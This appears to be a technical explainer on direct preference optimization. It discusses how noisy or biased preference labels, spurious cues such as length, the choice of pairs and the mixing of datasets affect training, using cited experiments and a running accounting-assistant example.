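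If fewer than half the labels are wrong, $1-2e$ is positive, so $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is. Random flips therefore don't change which of two directly compared responses is more likely to be preferred. They can change the order of responses that the dataset compares only indirectly, because large gaps shrink more than small ones. Suppose $A$ and $B$ have true rewards of 3 and 2.9. The dataset compares $A$ directly with a response whose reward is 0, but links $B$ to that response through another whose reward is 1.5. With 20% flips, $A$'s gap becomes 1.22, while $B$'s two gaps add up to 1.56, which puts $B$ ahead. Even with clean labels, the order can be wrong. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO can reverse it when the model cannot express the true reward.

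### Errors that depend on the kind of response

Suppose 70% of bookkeepers prefer a short, exact answer to a long one. If annotators wrongly record 30% of the short answer's wins as wins for the long answer, and never make the opposite mistake, the short answer wins only 49% of the recorded comparisons, and the dataset teaches the wrong preference. These errors affect 21% of the comparisons between short and long answers. The same number of random flips would have left the short answer ahead with 62%. If such comparisons make up a tenth of the dataset, these errors affect only about 2% of all labels, so a low overall error rate is weak evidence that the dataset teaches the right preferences.

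Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared two kinds of label error in simulations where the true reward is a weighted sum of features. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the weights DPO learned pointed about 22 degrees away from the true ones when labels were flipped at random, and about 34 degrees away when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With corrected labels, the deviation was about 9 degrees in both cases.

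### Memorising the errors

The limit on the reward gap assumes that training affects similar pairs alike, so that correct and flipped labels offset each other. A large model that sees the same pairs many times can instead learn each pair separately. The loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap widens in the direction of its label, and the other pairs no longer offset this. The model then learns to strongly prefer the worse response in the flipped pairs.

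A team can check for memorisation during training. If 20% of the labels are random errors, the model should be at most 80% confident in any label. If its implicit reward assigns an average probability of 95% to the training labels but only 65% to held-out labels, the model has memorised many of its training pairs. Stopping training earlier limits memorisation, but it also limits what the model learns from the correct labels.

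### How much added noise costs

Researchers measure the damage from wrong labels by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of a dataset's pairs and training on the result. Luo and colleagues did this with 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback and a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then used a separate reward model to compare the trained policy's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a policy trained by DPO on the original labels. The win rate fell from 50% with no added flips to 45.9% with 10% of pairs flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

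Another experiment, reported in *CompassDPO* (2026), shows that the damage from flipped labels can look small or large depending on the measure. It used a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on safety preferences. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate by only 2.4 points (44.2% to 41.8%). But the share of answers that one automatic judge classed as unsafe rose from 57.1% to 69.1%, and the share for another judge rose from 19.2% to 25.2%.

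All of these datasets contained errors before any labels were deliberately flipped. If 20% of the original labels are wrong at random and an experimenter flips 20% of all labels at random, some flips correct existing errors, and the total error rate becomes 32%. The largest reward gap the labels support falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The 0% point in such experiments already includes some loss from the original errors, so the curves understate the benefit of clean labels.

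### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

If a team knows the error rate, it can correct for it. Let $L$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled and $\bar{L}$ the loss with the label reversed. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, minimises

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L - e\,\bar{L}}{1-2e}$$

A wrong label swaps $L$ and $\bar{L}$. Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the losses for the wrong direction cancel, leaving the DPO loss on clean data. According to Chowdhury and colleagues, this correction means rDPO needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

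The formula also adds a constant push to every pair in the direction of its label, which doesn't fade once the model has fitted the pair. Because $L - \bar{L}$ equals minus the reward gap, the rDPO loss is the ordinary DPO loss minus $e/(1-2e)$ times the gap. At 20% flips, the push is 0.33. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO moves further in the wrong direction on flipped pairs, and rely on the correct pairs outnumbering them. This works on average, but it doesn't protect against memorising.

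Conservative DPO (cDPO), proposed in 2023, adds the loss for the reversed label instead of subtracting it, and minimises $(1-e)L + e\bar{L}$. The loss on a single pair is then lowest at a gap of $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$, which prevents extreme memorising. Noisy labels already shrink the learned reward, though, and cDPO shrinks it further. If 20% of labels are flipped and $e = 0.2$, a unanimous preference ends up with a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.39 under DPO.

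### Giving doubtful pairs less weight

Dr.DPO, from Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, does not need the error rate. With $z$ for the reward gap in favour of the label, its loss is

$$-\beta' \log\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\log \sigma(z)}{\beta'}\Big)\Big]$$

Dr.DPO multiplies each pair's DPO weight by $\sigma(z)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over the data. At the default $\beta'$ of 1, the multiplier is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward gives to the label. If that probability is 10%, DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.9, treating the low probability as an error to correct. Dr.DPO reduces this to 0.09 before dividing by the average, the same weight it gives a label with a probability of 90%. Training then concentrates on pairs whose labels have a probability near 50%.

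Dr.DPO gives more weight to the pairs that already fit best, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. This helps if the remaining pairs are wrong but hurts if they are correct and unusual. If casual users labelled most of a dataset and bookkeepers labelled a few pairs, the bookkeepers' labels would look like errors, and Dr.DPO would give them less weight.

Results for the two methods conflict. The table below includes the experiments above and a test from *PLC-DPO*, in which Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on 80 questions from the Vicuna set. The last row is from Wu and colleagues, who used the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Each cell shows how the result changed when added flips increased from 10% to 30%.

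| Evaluation | DPO | rDPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback prompts: win rate against DPO on the original labels | 45.9% → 34.5% | 49.4% → 40.0% | not tested |
| Vicuna questions: win rate against DPO on the original labels | not reported | 46.9% → 26.9% | 46.3% → 33.8% |
| Safety prompts: unsafe answers, first judge (lower is better) | 60.8% → 69.1% | 59.0% → 65.7% | 19.9% → 32.0% |
| Anthropic dialogues: reward accuracy | 62.3% → 58.5% | 62.7% → 60.6% | 65.4% → 62.7% |

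In the test by Luo and colleagues, rDPO with the true flip rate supplied recovered 3.5 to 5.5 points of win rate, part of what DPO had lost. cDPO did worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate, which fits the double shrinkage. Chowdhury and colleagues had earlier reported a much better result for rDPO. On film reviews with 40% of labels flipped, it matched DPO trained on clean labels, with an average reward of 0.99, against 0.88 for DPO trained on the flipped labels. But they used a small model on a simple task and kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality.

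On the safety data with no added label flips, Dr.DPO produced 17.0% unsafe answers and DPO produced 57.1%. Flipping 30% of the labels raised Dr.DPO's rate by 14.9 points and DPO's by 11.9, so Dr.DPO's lead doesn't come mainly from resisting the added flips. Wu and colleagues attribute its advantage on unaltered data to errors that were already there. That may be part of it, but in their own results Dr.DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7% when they flipped 40% of the labels. Random errors shouldn't improve a policy, so these win rates probably contain a good deal of chance or depend on something other than label quality.

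### Why the error rate is hard to know

If 74% of the labels favour one kind of response, the true preference could be 90% with 20% of the labels flipped at random, or 74% with none flipped. One label per pair is not enough to tell which. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, but the held-out labels usually contain the same errors as the training labels. Assuming too much noise can also increase error. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with no flips, rDPO's relative error was 0.445, while DPO's was 0.162.

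Some newer methods instead estimate how reliable each pair's label is. PLC-DPO compares the label with the current implicit reward and uses the result to set how much to treat the pair as correct, flipped or tied. RW-DPO, from Luo and colleagues, gives each pair a reliability weight and can reverse its label. Even with 30% of the labels flipped, both methods produced policies that beat DPO trained on the original labels, with win rates of 54.0% and 55.1%.

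Beating DPO doesn't mean the two methods found the wrong labels. In this test, PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, and both methods also beat DPO without added flips. RW-DPO flagged 30% to 31% of the flipped labels but also 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at most half its flags were right. Some of the benefit may come from training less hard on every doubtful pair. But Cho and colleagues found that removing label reversal from PLC-DPO lowered its average win rate from 59.0% to 51.6%, so gentler training probably isn't the whole explanation.

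### Cues that go with quality

A dataset with no wrong labels can still lead DPO to reward the wrong features. DPO rewards any feature that appears more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, whether it is accuracy, length, bulleted lists or flattery. In the original DPO experiments, GPT-4 preferred longer summaries, and that preference would carry over into any dataset it labelled.

Suppose every pair contains one complete and one incomplete answer. Annotators choose the complete answer 80% of the time and ignore length, but 70% of the complete answers are long, compared with 30% of the incomplete ones. Long answers then make up 62% of the chosen responses and 38% of the rejected ones. In pairs with one long and one short answer, annotators choose the long one 71% of the time.

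If the model can recognise completeness, the best fit gives length no weight. But recognising a complete answer about VAT takes knowledge, and a model that lacks it can lower its loss by rewarding length, which is easier to measure. That reward would no longer identify the more complete answers in the accounting assistant if the company's own model writes long answers that are no more complete than short ones.

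### Does DPO amplify misleading cues?

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, argue that DPO strengthens a model's reliance on misleading cues in the preference data. They study language models that recommend items such as films or books. The chosen response is an item the user picked, and the rejected response is one the user did not. Popularity is a misleading cue here because people often pick what a site shows them most. After DPO, the models recommended popular items more often and rare items less often.

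In their analysis, if a cue $E$ is commoner among chosen than rejected responses, its weight $w_E$ in the policy keeps increasing during training. They then bound the extra error in a new setting by

$$2C\,|w_E|\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p_{\text{train}}(E \mid x),\, p_{\text{test}}(E \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $C$ is a constant and TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the cue's frequency for a given prompt differs between training and use.

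The claim about growing weights needs two qualifications. First, a cue's weight in the reward grows from zero but levels off at the log-odds with which the cue wins, unless the model memorises pairs or the cue always wins. Amplification in the policy's own answers comes instead from a low beta, which can turn a 60:40 imbalance into near-certainty. Second, being more common among chosen responses is not enough for a cue to gain weight, as the example of complete answers shows.

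The bound is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that any error will occur. It also depends only on how often the cue appears. Suppose long answers stay just as common but are no longer better. The distance is then zero and the bound allows no extra error, although a reward based on length would now fail. Zhao and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't cover the case that matters most for a chat dataset, where the cue remains but no longer predicts quality.

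Their measurements of how often the right item appeared among a model's first ten recommendations are also mixed. When item popularity changed, three methods that used only SFT succeeded in 0.51% to 0.77% of cases, and four that used DPO succeeded in 0.76% to 1.02%. When users could see items that the site had rarely shown before, the SFT methods reached 0.50% to 0.59% and the DPO methods only 0.19% to 0.49%. The methods also differ in other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of DPO. It seems fair to conclude that DPO can strengthen a misleading cue, but not that it always generalises worse than SFT.

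### A procedure for checking the data

Having people relabel a random sample of pairs is the simplest and most informative check. They should see the two responses in random order and without the original label. If the new and old labels match in 304 of 400 pairs, agreement is 76%, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

The error rate this implies depends on how accurate the new labels are. If they are perfect, 24% of the old ones are wrong. If both sets contain independent errors at the same rate $e$, and annotators would otherwise agree, the expected agreement is $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so 76% agreement implies an error rate of about 14%. If some of the disagreement comes from differences in taste, the rate could be lower still. The accounting company can narrow this down by giving the same sample to general annotators and to bookkeepers. If general annotators mostly confirm the old labels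 but bookkeepers don't, the problem is preference shift, and correcting random errors won't solve it.

Language models can do some of the relabelling. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), three different models checked every label in a sample of 256 pairs of summaries on several topics, and the researchers reversed a label only when all three models marked it wrong. If each model were right 80% of the time and 20% of the labels were wrong, this rule would correct about 26 of the 51 wrong labels and wrongly reverse about 2 of the 205 correct ones. This calculation assumes the models make mistakes independently, but if all three favour long answers, they will agree on the same wrong corrections.

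The next check is to predict the labels from length alone, by guessing that the longer response is the chosen one. If about 50% of the guesses are right, length carries little information about the labels. Getting 70% right doesn't prove that annotators reward length, since the invented annotators above ignored it and the guesses were still right 71% of the time. But it does mean that a reward could reach 70% accuracy without understanding the answers, so an implicit reward with 72% accuracy on such data may have learned little besides length. The same test works for lists, compliments or confident phrases.

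The team can test whether the reward relies on length by measuring its accuracy on held-out pairs whose responses differ in length by less than, say, 10%. If the reward mostly tracks length, its accuracy will drop towards 50% on these pairs, while a reward that tracks completeness will keep most of its accuracy. The team can also write pairs in which one response is a padded version of the other, with the same content. If annotators prefer the padded version, length is influencing their judgements, but if only the reward prefers it, the reward has learned to use length as a proxy for some other quality that annotators preferred.

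Finally, someone who knows the subject should read the pairs on which old and new labels disagree. They should correct labels that were slips, and either mark a pair as a tie or remove it if both answers are equally good. If the disagreement comes from an unclear instruction to annotators, hundreds of other pairs may be affected too. Automatic methods are not yet a good substitute. For example, on a dataset with several human verdicts per pair, PLC-DPO gave "tie" an average weight of 0.081 for unanimous pairs and only 0.100 for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

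### What a second reward model can prove

Using an existing reward model to look for wrong labels is faster than reading hundreds of pairs, but the model will also disagree with some correct labels. In four open datasets, a reward model disagreed with 20% to 30% of the labels. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the reward model ranks 85% of pairs correctly, and its errors are independent of the label errors. It will disagree with 22% of the labels, and only 39% of those will be wrong. Reversing every label it disagrees with would raise the share of wrong labels from 10% to 15%.

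Even a perfect reward model couldn't determine whether an individual label is wrong. If nine in ten people prefer one response, a label for the other may be an error or the tenth person's real preference. If 20% of labels are flipped at random, about 31% of the labels for the less popular response reflect a real preference. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that, with one label per pair, finding every flip requires reward gaps that grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For 20,000 pairs, the gap must be about 10, which means near-total agreement on every pair.

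Cho and colleagues likewise warn against reading PLC-DPO's weights as an audit of the dataset. In their tests, the weight for "flipped" predicted where an independent reward model would disagree with the original label. A randomly chosen pair with such a disagreement had a higher weight than a randomly chosen pair without one 78% of the time. But two models that learned from similar data may share a bias, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wrong label than it appears.

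A reward model is more useful for deciding which pairs people should check. In the example with 10% wrong labels, a person who reads only the disputed pairs finds errors almost four times as often as in a random sample. The error rate must still come from the random sample, because the disputed pairs would greatly overstate it. If the disputes cluster in pairs where a long answer beat a short one, either the annotators or the reward model has a length bias, and relabelling a few dozen of those pairs will usually show which. For accounting answers, bookkeepers should do that relabelling, because a reward model trained on general chat may be as far outside its domain as the policy is.

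## Choosing and mixing preference pairs

Once the labels are reasonably clean, a team still has to decide whether to select training pairs by the quality of the chosen response, the quality of the rejected response, the difference in quality between them, or the task in the prompt. These criteria are hard to study separately because a better chosen response also widens the difference in quality.

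### How good the chosen response must be

Pan and colleagues ran DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already gone through SFT. They took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset. For each prompt, they gathered five responses and ranked them by their scores from a 27-billion-parameter reward model. Each training run used one rank as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table shows win rates, averaged over three runs, on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test that corrects for response length.

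| Chosen | Rejected | UltraFeedback | Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |

When the worst response was always the rejected one, every improvement in the chosen response raised the win rate. The gains did not hold on every benchmark, although Pan and colleagues describe them as universal. On UltraFeedback, scores for knowledge and truthfulness rose at each step, but scores for school mathematics and instruction following dipped before recovering. Training on the Open Assistant pairs made the model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which checks explicit requirements such as a word limit, fell from 74.3%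 to between 66.5% and 72.7%, depending on the pairs.

These runs can't show whether the better chosen responses or the wider difference caused the improvement, so Pan and colleagues also built datasets in which both responses improved together. With the average difference held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the chosen responses from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0%. With a difference of about 1.4, raising them from −6.59 to −3.56 increased it from 21.3% to 28.4%. The quality of the chosen responses therefore matters even when the difference stays the same.

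The ranks come from a reward model trained for general use, so an accounting company that copies this method should have bookkeepers check a sample of the top-ranked answers.

### How bad the rejected response must be

The last four rows of the table keep the best response as the chosen one and vary the rejected one. Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend, which is true of Open Assistant. On UltraFeedback, however, the win rate, the knowledge score and instruction following all rose each time the rejected responses got worse.

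Still, the effect on the win rate was small. Across the UltraFeedback runs, improving the chosen responses by 4.0 reward points raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected ones by 5.3 reward points raised it by 2.9. Per reward point, changing the chosen responses had about five times as much effect.

The frequency ratio from the theory of DPO suggests why. A good policy mostly writes responses like the chosen ones, so the result depends on how common such responses are among the chosen and rejected answers. Replacing one kind of clearly bad rejected answer with another barely changes this. For example, if the rejected answers to a VAT question contain gibberish instead of a recipe, the model learns much the same about how two plausible VAT answers compare.

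Pan and colleagues also considered rejected responses that the policy writes itself during training. Early on, the implicit rewards are close to zero, so every pair has about the same weight, and the average push against the policy's own responses is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

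This leaves SFT on the chosen responses plus a weak pull towards the reference policy. The approximation holds only while the reward gaps are small, but the experimental results matched it fairly well. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO had a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

SFT on the chosen responses is therefore a useful baseline for any preference dataset. If it does as well as DPO, the comparisons have added little. On UltraFeedback, DPO with the best and worst responses beat SFT by only 0.7 points in win rate on the chat test, but by 3.2 points on knowledge, 3.3 on instruction following and 5.1 on truthfulness.

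### Can weak pairs improve a stronger model?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues that preference training can succeed even when the chosen response is weak, because the model learns from the difference between the two responses. It builds on work by Yao and colleagues, who trained models on pairs of wrong answers in which one was closer to the truth. The models improved at tasks such as writing biographies. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, call it unreasonable to expect a model to write responses much better than the chosen ones.

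A small calculation shows how weak pairs could help. Suppose the accounting assistant already treats VAT correctly in 80% of its answers. Two weaker models supply the pairs. The chosen responses are correct 60% of the time and the rejected ones 40%. If the draws are independent and no other trait matters, DPO multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

$$\frac{0.6/0.4}{0.4/0.6} = 2.25$$

At a beta of 1, the assistant's odds of being correct rise from 4:1 to 9:1, or 90%. SFT on the same chosen responses would pull it down towards 60%. Pairs from much stronger models, with 95% of the chosen and 90% of the rejected responses correct, would multiply the odds by 2.11 and bring the assistant to 89%, so the weak pairs improve this trait about as much as the strong ones.

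Pairs of responses from two weak models can't teach information that both models lack. If neither model has learned a special VAT rule for imports, no response in the dataset will mention it, and only better responses can introduce it. As with pairs from any two sources, training on them also teaches whatever else sets the responses apart, such as length.

The two findings are therefore largely compatible. Better chosen responses can teach the model something it lacks, while a difference between weak responses can strengthen something it already does. The findings conflict only over whether the quality of the chosen responses limits how good the trained model can become. Pan and colleagues support such a limit with the special case, described earlier, in which DPO copies the distribution of chosen responses. With a lower beta, or with rejected responses from a weaker model, the optimal policy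 can exceed the quality of the chosen responses.

Pan and colleagues' own results may contain an example. Training on UltraFeedback's low and worst responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. The "low" responses may have been better than the SFT model's own answers, but the paper does not report how the reward model scored those answers.

To test directly whether a model can learn from pairs worse than its own responses, one could score the model's responses and then build pairs in which both responses score lower. One copy of the model would train on these pairs with DPO, a second on only the chosen responses with SFT, and a third on the pairs with DPO but with randomly shuffled labels. If only the first copy improves, the improvement came from the difference between the responses in each pair. If DPO stops helping once the chosen responses fall below the model's own level, their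 quality does limit what the model can learn. This matters for the accounting company because pairs from small models are much cheaper than expert answers.

### How large the difference should be

Researchers disagree about whether the two responses in a pair should differ greatly or moderately in quality. Pan and colleagues cite Khaki and colleagues (2024) and Gou and Nguyen (2024) as favouring large differences, and Pattnaik and colleagues (2024) and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) as favouring moderate ones.

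Part of the disagreement may come from how teams create large quality differences within pairs. A common method is to generate several responses to a prompt and pair the best with the worst. If quality follows a normal distribution, going from two responses to five widens the expected difference from 1.1 to 2.3 standard deviations. It also raises the expected quality of the chosen response from 0.6 to 1.2 standard deviations above average. A gain attributed to larger differences could therefore come from the higher quality of the chosen responses. Consistent with this, Khaki and colleagues got similar results whether they paired the best response with the worst or with a random one of the others.

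To separate the effect of the reward difference within pairs from that of chosen-response quality, Pan and colleagues kept the chosen responses and swapped the rejected ones. Widening the average difference from 1.9 to 3.5 reward points raised the win rate from 31.6% to 33.0%. In another dataset, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised the win rate from 28.4% to 29.2%. They also report larger gains, of 3.0 to 4.6 percentage points, from a comparison they describe as holding chosen quality constant. But the chosen responses in the wide-difference datasets scored 0.6 to 1.4 reward points higher, so those gains do not isolate the effect of the difference.

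Annotators make fewer mistakes on pairs whose answers differ clearly, but the model also learns such pairs quickly, and DPO then gives them little weight. A pair of plausible answers that differ in one journal entry may teach an accounting assistant more than a good answer paired with an off-topic one, provided the label is right. The best size of difference therefore probably depends on the annotators, since careful bookkeepers can label close pairs that casual raters would get wrong.

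In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested two filters on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset. The first kept only the 40% of pairs with the largest differences in reward-model score. It lowered both benchmark averages for both of the models they trained, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. The second kept every pair in which the reward model scored the chosen response higher by any margin, and it raised all four averages by 0.3 to 0.5 points. The first filter also discarded more data, which may explain some of the loss. Even so, a team with a limited budget would do better to drop doubtful pairs than to keep only those with the largest score differences.

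### Ratings instead of bare labels

Some datasets include a numerical rating for each response. Pan et al. and Djuhera et al. used scores only to select pairs, then trained on labels that record which response was preferred but not by how much.

A team can also put the ratings into the loss. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two ratings, and assume that people would prefer the higher-rated response with probability $p = \sigma(k\Delta)$. With $z$ for the difference in implicit reward, the loss becomes

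$$-p \log \sigma(z) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-z)$$

This is lowest at $z = k\Delta$, so a pair with a small difference in ratings is trained toward a small difference in reward. The formula is the same as conservative DPO with a separate error rate for each pair. The team can estimate $k$ from pairs that several people have compared. If 73% of those people prefer a response rated one point higher, $k$ is 1.

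The quality of the ratings limits how well the method works. Djuhera and colleagues note that GPT-4, which rated the responses in UltraFeedback, often gave both responses the same score, so the choice between them could be arbitrary. They also cite evidence that humans agreed with that dataset only 59% to 68% of the time.

Combining several ratings can also introduce errors. HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3, has human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and Djuhera and colleagues made preference pairs by comparing each answer's average rating. Suppose one answer is rated 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2, in that order, and another 4, 4, 5, 3 and 4. The second is less helpful and less correct, but it is preferred because its higher complexity and verbosity ratings raise its average to 4.0, compared with 3.8 for the first. An accounting company should put most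 of the weight on correctness and might give verbosity zero or negative weight.

Ratings also show whether a chosen response is good, whereas a preference label shows only that it was judged better than the rejected one. This may be the most valuable use of ratings, given how much the quality of chosen responses mattered in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

### Five open datasets with the same training

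Real datasets differ in all these respects at once, and in their tasks. Djuhera and colleagues compared five public ones. TuluDPO and ORPO (a dataset named after a training method) cover general tasks, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 focus on helpfulness, and Code-Preference-Pairs contains only programming. In the main experiments, they took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, both after SFT on the same data, and trained each model for one pass over each dataset with the same DPO settings. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, common sense, instruction following, mathematics and code.

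Djuhera and colleagues also annotated every pair, using Llama 3.3 70B to classify the prompt by task, difficulty and clarity, and FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, to score both responses. The 20% to 30% disagreement mentioned earlier is between FsfairX's scores and the labels in the four broader datasets. FsfairX agreed with the labels more often on code, probably because a bug or missing feature makes the worse response easier to spot. The arrows in the table show how the average benchmark score changed when they removed the pairs where FsfairX disagreed with the label.

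| Dataset | Approximate number of pairs | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 → 54.9 | 59.6 → 60.5 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 52.1 → 53.0 | 58.5 → 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 → 52.9 | 58.4 → 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 11,000 | 50.4 → 51.4 | 57.0 → 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.2 → 50.6 | 58.1 → 58.8 |

The filter helped in all ten cases, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though some of the removed labels were probably correct.

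TuluDPO came first for both models, but the comparison reflects dataset size as well as quality. At 128 pairs per update, one pass over TuluDPO takes about 2,130 updates and one pass over HelpSteer2 takes 83. Comparing quality alone would require samples of equal size. All 14 tests are benchmarks with checkable answers, so the ranking is weak evidence of which dataset produces responses that people prefer.

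Requests for information make up 38% to 51% of the four broader datasets. Mathematics varies much more, from 3% of HelpSteer2 to 17% of TuluDPO and 29% of ORPO. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that the number of mathematics pairs matters more than their share, because TuluDPO has about 46,000 pairs compared with ORPO's 13,000 and does better at mathematics. The scores only partly support this, because TuluDPO led on MATH, a set of competition problems, but ORPO led on the easier school problems of GSM8K. Both results held for both models.

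### UltraMix

Djuhera and colleagues then combined the datasets into a mixture called UltraMix:

1. They kept pairs with a clear prompt that was not very easy and a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one.
2. They dropped the quarter of each dataset with the lowest-scoring chosen responses. For Code-Preference-Pairs they kept only the top fifth, so that code would not dominate.
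3. They removed duplicate prompts, which left 170,000 pairs.
4. They added 17,000 pairs, mainly in mathematics and code, because the model trained on the smaller set had done poorly there.
5. They added 3,000 information and reasoning pairs with less clear prompts but high-scoring chosen responses.

UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, and training Llama on it took 8 GPU hours instead of 11. Llama's average score was 56.0 with UltraMix and 54.0 with TuluDPO, while Qwen's was 62.1 with UltraMix and 59.6 with TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues repeated the comparison on six more models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and UltraMix beat TuluDPO on all eight models by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

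They conclude that the filters work only in combination. Versions of the mixture that used only the prompt filter, only the reward-model filter, or everything except the reward-model filter all scored below unfiltered TuluDPO. But removing the disputed pairs from TuluDPO raised the score to 54.9 for Llama, almost half of UltraMix's gain, and to 60.5 for Qwen, over a third of the gain. Since 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, a team could start by filtering its best single dataset and add others only if they improve results on the team's own tests.

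The effect of the last step is doubtful. Djuhera and colleagues credit the 3,000 added pairs with raising Llama's average from 55.4 to 56.0, but according to their breakdown of sources, the final version has about 8,800 fewer UltraFeedback pairs than the previous one and 11,700 more from TuluDPO. The improvement could come from replacing UltraFeedback pairs with TuluDPO pairs.

They also adjusted the recipe after seeing benchmark results, then reported results on the same benchmarks. The results from the six extra models show that the mixture works for other models, but not that it would do as well on other tests. The accounting company could copy the procedure, but it should set the thresholds by how bookkeepers judge the resulting answers.

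### What code-only pairs did to other tasks

Code-Preference-Pairs covers a single task. Training Llama on it hardly changed the model's average score, from 50.1 to 50.2, but changed its scores on individual benchmarks a great deal.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Writing programs that pass tests | 57.9 → 70.7 | 72.7 → 84.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 46.8 → 56.2 | 51.6 → 52.1 |
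| GSM8K | School mathematics | 76.2 → 76.4 | 71.3 → 72.2 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 72.5 → 69.9 | 68.1 → 71.1 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a word refers to | 76.4 → 69.9 | 73.2 → 70.5 |
| HellaSwag | Picking a plausible continuation | 60.4 → 53.4 | 60.9 → 61.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science questions | 55.0 → 45.1 | 59.2 → 59.6 |

Llama and Qwen both became much better at programming, but Llama lost about ten points on science questions, while Qwen lost none. HumanEval scores rose for all eight models. ARC-Challenge scores fell for six of them, by 1.4 to 9.9 points, and WinoGrande scores fell for all eight, by 1.2 to 6.5 points.

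The number of DPO updates alone doesn't explain the losses, since UltraFeedback is about the same size and raised Llama's ARC-Challenge score to 56.9. Llama and Qwen had the same SFT data, preference pairs and DPO settings, so much of the difference between their results must come from the original models.

DPO has no direct way to prevent such losses. Training on code also changes parameters that the model uses for science questions, and the dataset has no science pairs to counteract those changes. The amount of damage depends on how closely the model's handling of code is tied to its handling of other text.

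It is unclear whether Llama lost knowledge. Its scores fell most on ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which evaluation software usually grades by comparing the probabilities the model gives to ready-made answers. Its score did not fall on GSM8K, where it writes out its own solution. Code training may have distorted the probabilities of short plain-language answers while leaving the knowledge intact. Having the model answer the ARC-Challenge science questions in its own words could test this.

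The dataset's chosen programs include explanatory comments and its rejected ones contain inserted bugs, but some pairs differ only in their comments. DPO could therefore have learned to reward comments as well as correct code. Comments can't explain the gain on HumanEval, which runs the programs, but learning to favor them might have affected the model elsewhere. Other narrow datasets may not have this feature, so results from this one don't show how training on pairs about law or accounting would affect a model.

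Mixing in other tasks may avoid the problem. UltraMix includes about 14,000 pairs from Code-Preference-Pairs, and Llama trained on it scored 58.7 on ARC-Challenge and 69.1 on HumanEval, close to the 70.7 it scored on HumanEval after training on code alone. But UltraMix is more than three times as large as the code dataset, and Llama trained only on TuluDPO scored 67.2 on HumanEval, so the comparison doesn't show how many general pairs are enough. The accounting company could measure this by training on equally large sets with 100%, 50% and 10% accounting pairs, then testing each model on both accounting questions and general tasks.

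## Covering the responses the model will write

Cleaning and mixing a dataset improves the comparisons it contains, but the policy can write responses that no annotator compared. For example, an accounting assistant will write journal entries, and training it with DPO on chat pairs changes how likely each entry is, even if the dataset contains no journal entries.

### What happens to a response outside the data

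Pan and colleagues prove a theorem about such responses. If response $y$ to prompt $x$ appears in none of the pairs, a training step on the DPO loss leaves its probability as it was:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

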